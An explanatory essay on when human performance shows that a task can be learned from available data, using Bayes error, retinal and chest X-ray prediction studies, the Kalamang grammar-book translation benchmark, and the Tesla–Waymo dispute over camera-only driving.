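# Whether human performance shows that a task can be learned from the available data

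## The inference and the conditions it depends on

The inference from human performance is the step from "people can do this task" to "a learning system can learn it from the available data". Engineers rely on it when deciding whether a project is worth starting, and forecasters rely on it when guessing what software will do next. It often sounds too obvious to need an argument, as when someone reasons that a camera must record enough to steer by because drivers steer mainly by sight.

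A learning system is a program that acquires a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example pairs an input with the right answer, called a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or an X-ray with a diagnosis. The system's model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters gradually to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. A neural network is a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic units, often with millions of parameters or more.

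The input is the information that a person or system has while doing one instance of the task. The training data are the recorded examples and texts that the system learns from, usually long before it does that instance. A model can memorise its training data and still fail on anything new, so engineers measure it on a test set of examples kept out of training. A task is learnable from a given set of data if a practical training procedure reaches a stated level of performance with it, so a task may be learnable from a million examples but not from a thousand.

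The inference combines the claim that the input contains the answer with the claim that a system can learn the skill from the training data. Human performance supports the first claim much more strongly than the second. Someone who reads Hungarian can tell from a page of a novel whether the hero has died, so the page contains the answer. But a program could not necessarily learn to answer such questions from twenty Hungarian pages, each labeled "yes" or "no". The reader spent years learning the language, and the twenty pages contain very little of what the reader learned.

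### A working rule from 2020

George3d6, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, made the inference one of four rules of thumb in *When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* (2020), from the machine-learning software company MindsDB. The rule is that a generic neural network can probably solve a problem if a person can solve it, if an equally large network has already handled inputs and outputs of similar size, and if the input includes most of the relevant context that a person would have. George3d6 rates the chance of success as high, though lower than for a problem that another machine-learning method has already solved. George3d6 does not claim to have proof for any of the rules and presents them as drawn from practice, the kind of advice one gives a customer who asks whether a project is feasible.

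The easy case is telling apart two unfamiliar, plainly different objects in black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels. People would soon learn to do this, and George3d6 expects almost any network with millions of parameters to do so after about a hundred examples. The stock market is a hard case because a human investor reads earnings calls, studies the managers and perhaps talks to customers, so a network given only past prices has a different task.

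A third example is predicting a printing machine's yield from temperature and humidity. An engineer would run the machine under various conditions and fit an equation, and a learning system can do the same with the same numbers. But the engineer would also suspect that the yield is zero at 4,000 °C, because the machine will have melted, and no record of ordinary working days contains that fact. George3d6 mentions this as a limit on the method. "Context" therefore includes both information about the particular case, such as the missing earnings calls, which someone could add to the input, and general knowledge, such as the fact that metal melts, which the engineer had before ever seeing the printer.

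### What a human error rate proves

Whether an input contains the answer is a matter of degree, and the standard measure of what is missing is the Bayes error: the lowest error rate that any method can reach from a given input. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer. An ideal method would know the exact probability of every answer given every input, and would always choose the likeliest. It would still go wrong whenever a less likely answer turned out to be the true one. Its error rate is

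$$R^*(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \max_y P(Y = y \mid X)\,\right],$$

that is, the chance that the likeliest answer is wrong, averaged over the inputs. If every input fixes its answer, the Bayes error is zero. For real tasks nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the probabilities.

In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a handbook for engineering teams, the computer scientist Andrew Ng gets around this by using human performance to estimate the Bayes error. If people err at rate $h$ on an input, the Bayes error for that input is at most $h$, because whatever people do with the input is itself a method, and the best possible method is at least as good as theirs.

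Ng gives the example of diagnosing X-rays, where a typical person with a little basic training has an error rate of 15%, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Ng takes 2% as human-level performance because the team's result shows that the optimal error is no higher than that, though it may well be lower. The other three figures are also upper limits on the optimal error, but looser ones. If a system errs on 10% of the images, comparing it with the junior doctor suggests that the work may be finished, while comparing it with the team shows that the error could still fall by at least eight percentage points.

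This one set of images has four human baselines, which are measurements of human performance on the task under stated conditions. A claim that a machine "matches people" at reading X-rays means little until we know which people. All four kinds of reader look at the same images, so the gap between 15% and 2% comes from what the readers had learned and from the team's chance to argue.

The bound holds only for the input that the people used. Suppose 1,000 images are identical in every pixel, and 700 of them come from patients with the disease. A method that sees only the image cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is answer "disease" every time and err on 300. Always answering "healthy" would give 700 errors, and random guessing would average more than 300. The Bayes error from the image alone is therefore 30%. Suppose a doctor who also has each patient's history errs on only 20 of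 the same images. Using that 2% as the Bayes error for the image alone would understate it by a factor of fifteen. In symbols, with $Z$ for the history, the doctor's result is an upper bound on $R^*(X, Z)$ but not on $R^*(X)$, which can never be lower than $R^*(X, Z)$ and may be far higher.

Labels can also introduce such mismatches. In a letter to readers, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, Ng points out that the person who labels an X-ray as cancer may have relied on a tissue biopsy, while the algorithm has to learn the diagnosis from images alone. The letter also describes a different problem with $h$, using the example of inspectors who label photographs of phones as scratched or not. They all ignore scratches under 1 mm and report those over 3 mm, but they disagree about the ones in between. If a second inspector contradicts the first on one phone in ten, the measured human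 error is 10%. If they then agree on a threshold of 1.5 mm, the error falls even though the photographs haven't changed. The bound still holds when inspectors disagree, but it limits only the error in predicting one inspector's labels, and most people mean more than that by "the right answer".

### Four conditions

Even where the bound applies cleanly, it settles only the claim about the input. That some method reaches 2% on a set of X-rays doesn't tell anyone how to find that method, or whether a hospital's archive holds enough to find it from. For the inference to go through as a whole, four conditions have to hold:

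1. *Same input.* While performing the task, the system gets the information that the person uses.
2. *Recorded knowledge.* The training data carry what the person had to learn in order to do the task.
3. *Supplied prior knowledge.* What the person already knew reaches the system in some other way.
4. *Feasible learning.* A practical procedure can extract the skill from the examples and the computing power at hand.

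The direct way to check the same-input condition is to test the person and the machine with the same information about the task. In the example above, that means withholding the patient's history from the doctor or giving it to the model. This is often harder than it seems, because people are poor judges of what information they are using. A doctor who used the history may sincerely believe that the diagnosis came from the image alone.

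Ng illustrates the point about recorded knowledge with a cat detector. A team trains it on pictures from websites, and it does well on a test set of more website pictures. It then does badly in a phone app, because users' photographs are blurrier, darker and of lower resolution. A person recognises the cat in both kinds of picture, so both contain enough information to identify it, but the training data lack pictures like the users'.

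Prior knowledge is whatever a learner brings to a task before its first example, from evolution, upbringing or earlier training. A system can get some of it by training on other material. As MindsDB notes, a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, learns new sets of images much faster than one that starts from nothing. Designers can also supply knowledge by hand. For *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues flipped every right-eye photograph so that it looked like a left eye. The two eyes are near mirror images, and because of the flip the network didn't have to learn this from its roughly two thousand training pictures. Knowledge can also be built into the form of the model as an inductive bias, a preference among answers that fit the data equally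 well. Every learner has some such preference, because a finite set of examples always fits many rules and can't determine which one to use.

Whether learning is feasible depends largely on sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to reach a given performance. A task can have a Bayes error of zero and still be unlearnable by any practical procedure, as with a well-made cipher when the learner lacks the key. The objection that this condition comes close to restating the conclusion has some merit. Watching a person do the task gives almost no evidence about whether the condition holds. That evidence has to come from other machines on other tasks, which is why George3d6's rule is based on whether a network of the same size has already handled inputs and outputs of similar size.

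The inference depends on these conditions, but a system may succeed without them. If it lacks something that people use, it may find another cue that works as well or better. A failed condition therefore removes human performance as a reason to expect success, without giving a reason to expect failure.

### Why human failure proves much less

Ng's bound doesn't support the reverse inference, that if people can't do a task, the information isn't in the data. The bound makes $h$ only an upper limit on the Bayes error, and a system can do better than people. In one of Ng's examples, people get 10% of a set of noisy recordings wrong and a system gets 8% wrong. A lower limit needs other grounds, such as the identical images above, where no measurement could separate the 700 from the 300. Images that only look alike to a doctor may still contain information that distinguishes them, as two lines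 of medical research show.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, a 2017 preprint of a paper published in a journal in 2018, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted risk factors for heart disease, including several that nobody had thought such photographs contained. On two groups of new patients, 12,026 and 999 people, the network predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score for "male" to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. For most predictions of sex, the network gave weight to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

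In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested how well doctors can tell a patient's sex from the retina, which Poplin and colleagues had not done. Before any training, 26 ophthalmologists performed no differently from chance or from 31 people with no expertise. The researchers then taught the ophthalmologists to recognise retinal features identified with the help of a neural network, and their scores rose by a very large margin (a Cohen's d of 2.63, where 0.8 already counts as large). So the differences had been visible to the human eye all along. Presumably no one had learned to see them because doctors don't need to work out a patient's sex from the retina.

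In 2020 Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, remarked that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) did so in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, with an AUC of 0.93 on about 175,000 photographs. But according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from other sources. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, got an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients. Even a simple statistical model does fairly well with the right measurements. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults from features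 such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. These results show that the signal is real and that its strength depends on which people are photographed.

A model's performance also depends on the number of training examples. In the 2025 study, Delavari and colleagues list earlier results for predicting sex from retinal images alongside the size of each training set. Poplin's group reached 0.97 with nearly 1.8 million images. The result was 0.73 with 3,306 images, and only 0.60 in one study with 2,170. These studies differ in patients and models, and Munk's 0.80 came from 135,667 photographs, so size can't explain all of the variation. Still, a team with two thousand images and a result of 0.60 could easily have concluded that the retina holds almost no information about a person's sex. Machine failure, like human failure, is weak evidence that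 information is absent, and for much the same reason.

In the second line of research, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. On chest X-rays the AUC was about 0.97 to 0.99 when the training and test patients came from the same collection, and 0.91 to 0.98 when they came from different ones. The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with about 0.65. The networks still performed well on images filtered until the radiologists among the researchers could no longer recognize them as X-rays. Training a network on data with an equal distribution of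 diseases did lower the AUC substantially, to 0.75. The researchers couldn't say which features of the image carry the information.

The evidence on human performance is weaker here than in the retinal work. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, says without qualification that clinical experts cannot identify race from such images. The published article says "often when clinical experts cannot" and describes a widely held but tacit belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. This is reasonable expert opinion, but it isn't a measured human baseline. Given the retinal experiment, it would also be useful to know how well radiologists do after being shown what to look for, but that can't be tested yet because nobody knows which features to show them.

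Later work has also complicated the evidence about machines. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly, and the experiments suggested that the models were picking up confounders, meaning other traits that happen to go with race in a given group of patients. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

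A confounder doesn't make the reverse inference valid. If a trait visible in the image is correlated with race among these patients, the image contains information about their race, whether or not any radiologist can detect that information. The heart study shows that the correlation may not hold in other populations. The probabilities in the formula for Bayes error are specific to a population, and a cue that predicts well in one hospital's archive can be nearly useless in another's.

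## Learning to translate from one grammar book

A test with matched materials gives a person and a machine the same information about the task. Researchers can't arrange one for most skills, because the person has already practised for years, but it is easier with a new language. An adult can start learning one with only a grammar, a word list and some example sentences, and researchers can give a program the same three things.

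*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test for large language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text from huge collections of it, in a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the web, so a model has probably seen at least a little of any language used there. The test uses Kalamang, a language with almost no web presence that fewer than 200 people speak in the west of New Guinea. The newsletter *True Zero-shot MT* gives further reasons for the choice. Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, whose vocabulary might help a model, and its Latin alphabet is easy for language models to process. The researchers also had the Kalamang-speaking community's permission.

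The linguist Eline Visser, who co-authored the benchmark, wrote the grammar and published it in 2022. It is more than 500 pages long and describes the sounds, word forms and sentence structure of Kalamang for linguists, not for people learning to speak it. *Cartridges* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, lists the other materials: a bilingual word list, 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and shorter extracts from the book.

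The book also has over a thousand example sentences of its own. One of them, which Aycock, Stap and colleagues reproduce in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate". It begins *bal se sor=at na*, and a line underneath, called a gloss, labels the parts: *bal* is "dog", *sor* is "fish", *at* marks the object and *na* is "consume". The rest of the book is mostly prose explaining the rules the sentences follow.

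The researchers put the materials into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers, rather than training the models on them. For Kalamang, then, the prompt serves as the training data, and whatever the model learned in pretraining is its prior knowledge.

### One reader's score

The human baseline comes from Garrett Tanzer, the benchmark's first author. According to *True Zero-shot MT*, he started from scratch, read the grammar for more than ten hours, and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. The test had 50 short sentences in each direction.

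The benchmark's measure, chrF, compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the short sequences of characters that they share:

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the translation's character sequences that also occur in the reference, $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, and $\beta$ sets how much more $R$ counts than $P$. A translation identical to the reference scores 100. Some later studies use chrF++, which also counts whole words and usually gives scores a few points lower, so the two measures' scores can't be compared directly.

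*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzer scored 57.0 translating from English into Kalamang, while the best model of 2023 scored 45.8. Like the doctors' error rate on X-rays, Tanzer's score limits the best possible performance from one side. The materials are enough for a reader with his background to reach 57.0, so a lack of information about Kalamang can't explain the models' 11-point shortfall. The shortfall must come from what the models brought to the book or how they used it. A better reader might score higher with the same pages, and a reader who had never opened a reference grammar might score much lower. The benchmark uses a learner as its baseline because native-level translation may be out of reach with these materials, for people as well as machines.

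### Models with room for the whole book

The models of 2023 couldn't fit the whole book in a prompt, so the researchers had to select parts of it. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take prompts of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). *The One and a Half Gemini* reproduces a post in which Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, reported that the model scored 58.3 when translating into Kalamang with the book and word list in the prompt. Dean wrote that its translations were almost random without these materials.

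That is 1.3 points above Tanzer's score. When Shaw and colleagues later ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they estimated the statistical uncertainty of its scores at about three points either way, so Gemini and Tanzer are best treated as tied.

For translation into English, however, Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* gives quality ratings of 5.52 out of 6 for the human learner and 4.36 for Gemini. Google's announcement, Pichai and Hassabis's *Our next-generation model*, claims a level similar to a person's only for translation into Kalamang. But Aycock and colleagues point out that Google had the person behind the human baseline rate the model's translations alongside his own. He was not fluent in Kalamang and had a stake in the result. The two comparisons also use different measures, so they don't show whether Gemini was really weaker at translating into English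 or whether a human judge noticed faults that chrF misses.

### Which pages helped

A model can match a person's score without learning the way the person did. Aycock and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system or its materials one at a time to see which matter. They separated the book's example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each portion to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the Pro model. They also merged the two sets of test sentences into one set of 100 and used it for both translation directions. The scores are in chrF++.

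| Materials in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and separate sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's example sentences, word list and separate sentence pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book's text. Adding them to the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and slightly lowered the score for translation into English. The 3.6-point gain nearly disappeared when the researchers laid out the example sentences neatly with their glosses, which scored 33.7 without the explanations. Gemini scored higher, at 38.9, with a prompt of about 800 tokens containing only the example sentences most similar to the one it had to translate.

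The explanations did double the score of a model given nothing else. But they mention many Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. They concluded that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the words in them. They also trained a small translation model for an hour on the example sentences alone. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost exactly what Gemini scored with the whole book.

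Shaw and colleagues found much the same when GPT-4.1 translated into Kalamang. Its chrF score was 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. With the parallel sentences but not the grammar, it scored about the same as Tanzer.

Tanzer, by contrast, began by reading the grammar for more than ten hours. Aycock and colleagues cite education research finding that people learn to solve problems more efficiently from explained examples than by working out the principles alone, and tentatively suggest that people and language models learn translation differently. This comparison is well supported on the models' side but not on the human side, because nobody has repeated the ablation on people. Tanzer had all the materials, and with the sentences alone he might have scored 30 or 55.

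Someone might have argued in 2023 that models would learn Kalamang because a person had learned it from a grammar book. They would have been right about the outcome, at least for translation into Kalamang, but probably wrong about the reason. The mistake would matter for a language with a good grammar book but hardly any translated sentences. A linguist might still learn to translate it, but a model like Gemini 1.5 Flash would have few of the examples it relied on most.

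### Whether models can use grammar rules at all

Aycock and colleagues found a similar pattern with Nepali and Guarani, using a separate grammar book for each, so their result isn't peculiar to Kalamang. But later experiments suggest that models can make some use of stated grammar rules. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, made new languages by enciphering French and Latin. Their cipher changes the letters but keeps the grammar regular, so the French rule that turns *journal* into *journaux* still applies, in unrecognisable spelling. Each of the 1,400 basic test items had its own key, which makes it very unlikely that a model had been trained on the language. Many of the test words did not appear in the grammar excerpts, so the model had to apply a rule to them rather than copy an example. Explanations helped, though less as the grammar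 became more complex. Training a model on worked solutions improved its results considerably, but the improvement carried over poorly to unfamiliar or harder kinds of grammar.

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, removed example sentences altogether. They generated pairs of artificial languages from formal rules, gave a model the complete set of rules and asked it to translate a sentence from one language into the other. Because the rules determine the right answer, the researchers could count exact matches. OpenAI's GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules a human language would need, and it also dropped noticeably once sentences passed 20 words. A different word order in the target language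 had almost no effect on accuracy. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated, which is consistent with the importance of vocabulary in the Kalamang results.

Petty and colleagues also scored the same answers with chrF-type measures and found that these strongly overstated how often the translations were right. Translations into Kalamang that score 58 could therefore include many faulty sentences, as could Tanzer's, which scored 57. But his errors may differ in kind from a model's, so a tie in chrF could hide a real difference. Petty and colleagues summarize the Kalamang research as showing that models fell short of the human baseline, which matches the ratings for translation into English but not the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang.

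Training also affects how much a model gets from a book. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with four billion parameters, to translate languages other than Kalamang using reference materials in the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several translations of each sentence and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. With Kalamang materials in the prompt, the model's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, while ordinary supervised training on the same languages raised it only to 28.6. All three tests used the same Kalamang materials, so the original model's low score was weak evidence of how much those materials contained.

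Grammar again mattered least. When the researchers trained and tested the model without the dictionary, its score fell to 26.3. The score was 27.3 without sentence pairs and 33.2 without grammar passages. However, the small effect of the grammar may partly reflect a poor choice of passages. Each prompt contained only two, which a program had picked by matching strings of letters, whereas a person who needs the rule for marking objects looks it up in the table of contents.

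### How well matched the two sides were

Tanzer and the models had almost the same information about Kalamang. He could also use the internet, but since it contains almost no Kalamang, it would mainly have helped with general questions about grammar. Aycock and colleagues suggest that he may also have learned from the test itself. The 50 Kalamang sentences he had to translate into English gave him more Kalamang to study, and he had weeks to go back over them. A model that gets each sentence in a separate prompt can't learn from the other test sentences.

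Tanzer and the models differed much more in prior knowledge. Shaw and colleagues call Tanzer a linguist, while *True Zero-shot MT* identifies him only as the benchmark's first author. Either way, he knew what a reference grammar was for and cared enough to spend weeks with one. The models were trained on trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, presumably including a good deal of linguistics and many other languages. No one has measured how much Tanzer's or the models' prior knowledge contributed here, as researchers have tried to do with video games. Both used the same book, but a tie between them can't show which learned more efficiently from it.

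The comparison would also fail if the models already knew some Kalamang. Their scores without materials suggest that they didn't. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 and GPT-4.1 scored 17.4, on slightly different measures, which is about what one would expect from guessing and copying names. In slides for their study, Aycock and colleagues argue that the models didn't know Kalamang because its first grammar appeared only in 2022. This is weaker evidence, because Visser had published a Kalamang dictionary online in 2020 and companies train new models on newer text. Researchers need to test each new model without materials, since Visser's book is free to download. *SIEVE* (2026) still uses the benchmark but doesn't print its sentences, to avoid leaking them into future training data.

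The test sentences can also make the task easier, though less obviously. In *Translation or Recitation*, Chen, He and colleagues ask whether high scores for rare languages reflect better methods or just how the benchmark was assembled. In Aycock and colleagues' experiment, adding about 400 sentence pairs to the whole book and word list raised Gemini's score by 5.4 points when translating into Kalamang and 6.5 into English. If those sentences resemble the test sentences more than the book's examples do, both Tanzer and the models had an easier task than "learning from one grammar book" suggests.

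Finally, the human baseline is one person, whereas the X-ray example had a range of readers. Shaw and colleagues tested a second person on another language, Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in and around northeast Nigeria but little digital text. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 English sentences using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. The linguist analysed each sentence, looked up the words, found the relevant sections of the grammar and adjusted the word order and endings. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice, using the dictionary both times, once with the full grammar and once with only the grammar's example sentences.

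The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF, against 17.7 for GPT-4.1 with the full grammar and 19.2 with the examples. Shaw and colleagues also had native speakers translate the results back into English and asked an English speaker to compare them with English translations of a native speaker's Kanuri. A score of 100 means that the judge preferred the linguist's or model's version as often as the native speaker's. For meaning, the linguist scored 27, while GPT-4.1 scored 21 with the full grammar and 29 with the examples. The uncertainties are six or seven points, so none of these gaps is reliable.

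The person and the model again scored about the same, but at a third of Tanzer's score. The Kanuri sentences were longer and harder. One, for example, advised wearing gloves and safety glasses before using a grass cutter. GPT-4.1 did better on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, scoring up to 32.6, but this was still far below its score in Kalamang. The language, book, sentences and reader all differed between the two tests, and each test had only one reader, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap between the two human scores was due to the reader.

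## Driving with cameras alone

Tesla, the carmaker run by Elon Musk, is trying to build cars that drive themselves with cameras and a neural network. Its main American rival, Waymo, began as Google's self-driving project. Waymo's cars also use radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which maps the surroundings in three dimensions with laser pulses. The companies' disagreement over sensors has become the most public example of the inference from human performance.

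When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, Musk defended the decision in a post that Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reproduces. He wrote that people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks should be the only way to a general solution. In early 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, made the narrower claim that the cameras already capture enough information.

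Elluswamy claims only that the input contains the information needed to drive, and human driving is good evidence for that. It shows that sight is enough to drive as well as people do. It can't show that nothing else works, so it doesn't support Musk's "only way" claim. Waymo already carries passengers in driverless cars that use lidar, although Musk might reply that a service confined to mapped cities isn't a general solution.

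Musk also wrote that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than signal. An extra sensor can't raise the Bayes error, but a practical system can still get worse if it handles disagreements between sensors badly, so Tesla's trouble with radar is evidence about its software in 2021. By contrast, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that its models perceived far more with all three sensors than with one or more removed, though he gives no figures.

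Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, answered the camera argument in a talk in August 2026. "Humans of course can drive with just eyes," he said, according to Carscoops, and he called cameras a reasonable choice for matching people or assisting a driver. So he accepts that human driving shows what is possible with vision alone, but only up to human-level performance. He thinks a car with nobody at the wheel has to be much safer than that, and that with weak sensing, safety stops improving too early. His example was a dust storm in Phoenix, in which lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible to the cameras. He added that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work, which may well be true but applies to Waymo's cars as much as to Tesla's.

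### Eyes and cameras

The argument for driving with cameras alone assumes that a car's cameras supply roughly the same information as a driver's eyes. Whether this same-input condition holds depends on the hardware.

A person with normal eyesight can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so a camera needs around 60 pixels per degree to match that resolution. A five-megapixel 4:3 sensor is about 2,600 pixels wide. With a lens that covers 50 degrees, it records 52 pixels per degree, which is close to the eye's resolution, but with a lens that covers 120 degrees, it records only 22. Waymo says its newest cameras have 17 megapixels, which would give about 95 and 40 pixels per degree with the same lenses. The eye is this sharp only in a small central patch, so drivers keep moving their eyes to see what matters, whereas a set of cameras can cover every direction at once. A driver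 may therefore read a distant sign that is blurred in a wide-angle camera's image, but miss a cyclist whom a rear camera records clearly.

Dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record in one picture, matters most when the sun is low. A camera with too little dynamic range either turns the road ahead into a white patch or darkens the picture until a pedestrian in the shade disappears. No software can recover what the sensor failed to record. Processing the image can lose more information. In April 2025 Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated its cameras' trouble with glare, apparently by giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. If so, the earlier cars were discarding information that their cameras had captured.

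Drivers also lower the visor, lean forward to look around a pillar, and turn on the wipers to see better. A car's cameras can't lean, and a raindrop that hides very little of the view through a windscreen can blur most of the picture on a small lens. Waymo fits its sensors with cleaning systems and says that drops, grime and ice can interfere with cameras on conventional cars.

Human drivers also use senses other than sight. Waymo says the microphones on its cars often pick up a siren, and the direction it is moving in, before the cameras can see the vehicle. But many countries license deaf drivers, so hearing can't be essential to ordinary driving. Drivers can feel through the seat and the inner ear when a car tilts or its tyres slide. Modern cars have better data on this than people do, because they measure acceleration and wheel speed for stability control. "Cameras alone" describes only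 how a Tesla perceives the road, since the car measures its own motion in other ways. Recordings of skilled manual work seldom include comparable data on touch.

Tesla has boasted that every three and a half minutes its customers' cars cover half a million miles, more than most people drive in a lifetime. A teenager learns to drive with far less practice, having spent some sixteen years learning how people and objects move. But Tesla's total mileage doesn't show that the condition on recorded knowledge is met, because it doesn't reveal how often the training data include rare driving conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust it had used to train and test the software that detects poor visibility.

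### Matching people and surpassing them

Like the doctors' error rates on X-rays, the human rate of $h$ injury crashes per million miles is only an upper limit on the rate of the best method with the same view of the road. It gives no reason to think that the best method could have a tenth as many injury crashes. Dolgov is right about this, and Musk doesn't address it in his argument.

The figure doesn't show that a tenth is unattainable either. The average human rate includes people who were drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, and many of them crashed into things that were in plain view. Tesla made much the same point in a post about computers never getting sleepy. A camera system that paid constant attention might beat the average driver by a wide margin even if it saw no better.

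The size of the margin depends on the share $u$ of crashes in which nobody with that view could have seen the danger in time. If the human crash rate is $h$, a driver with perfect attention and judgement would still crash at a rate of $u h$. Waymo estimates that in Austin people have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars have 0.52. A perfect driver with human eyesight would have 0.33 if $u$ is 10%, which is fewer than Waymo's cars, but 0.98 if $u$ is 30%, which is nearly twice Waymo's rate. Dolgov's argument works only if $u$ is large, and a single case of a pedestrian in a dust storm doesn't show how large it is.

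$u$ is also not fixed, because a driver who notices poor visibility can slow down or stop. A robotaxi that pulls over whenever fog comes in may be very safe, but its passengers will arrive late. Weak sensing can therefore make the service less reliable instead of less safe, provided the car can detect when its cameras can't see.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Teslas using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can detect when visibility is poor. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility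 Conditions* (2024).

When NHTSA upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The closing summary of the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that the cameras' view is impaired and to warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD failed to recognise common conditions that reduced visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be more, because limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

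Tesla started work on better detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These crashes are weaker evidence against cameras than they may seem. People recognise fog and glare by looking, so a picture of the road usually contains enough information to show that visibility is poor. When software fails to detect this, the fault is usually in the software rather than the cameras. The undetected vehicles are more worrying, but nobody has established whether an attentive person would have seen them in the same footage. This would be easy to test by showing drivers the recordings. If they spotted the vehicle in time, the fault would lie with the software, and if they saw only glare, it would lie with the cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the videos.

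People also crash in fog, so a fair comparison would need the number of miles that FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust. That mileage isn't available. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and car model, but not by weather.

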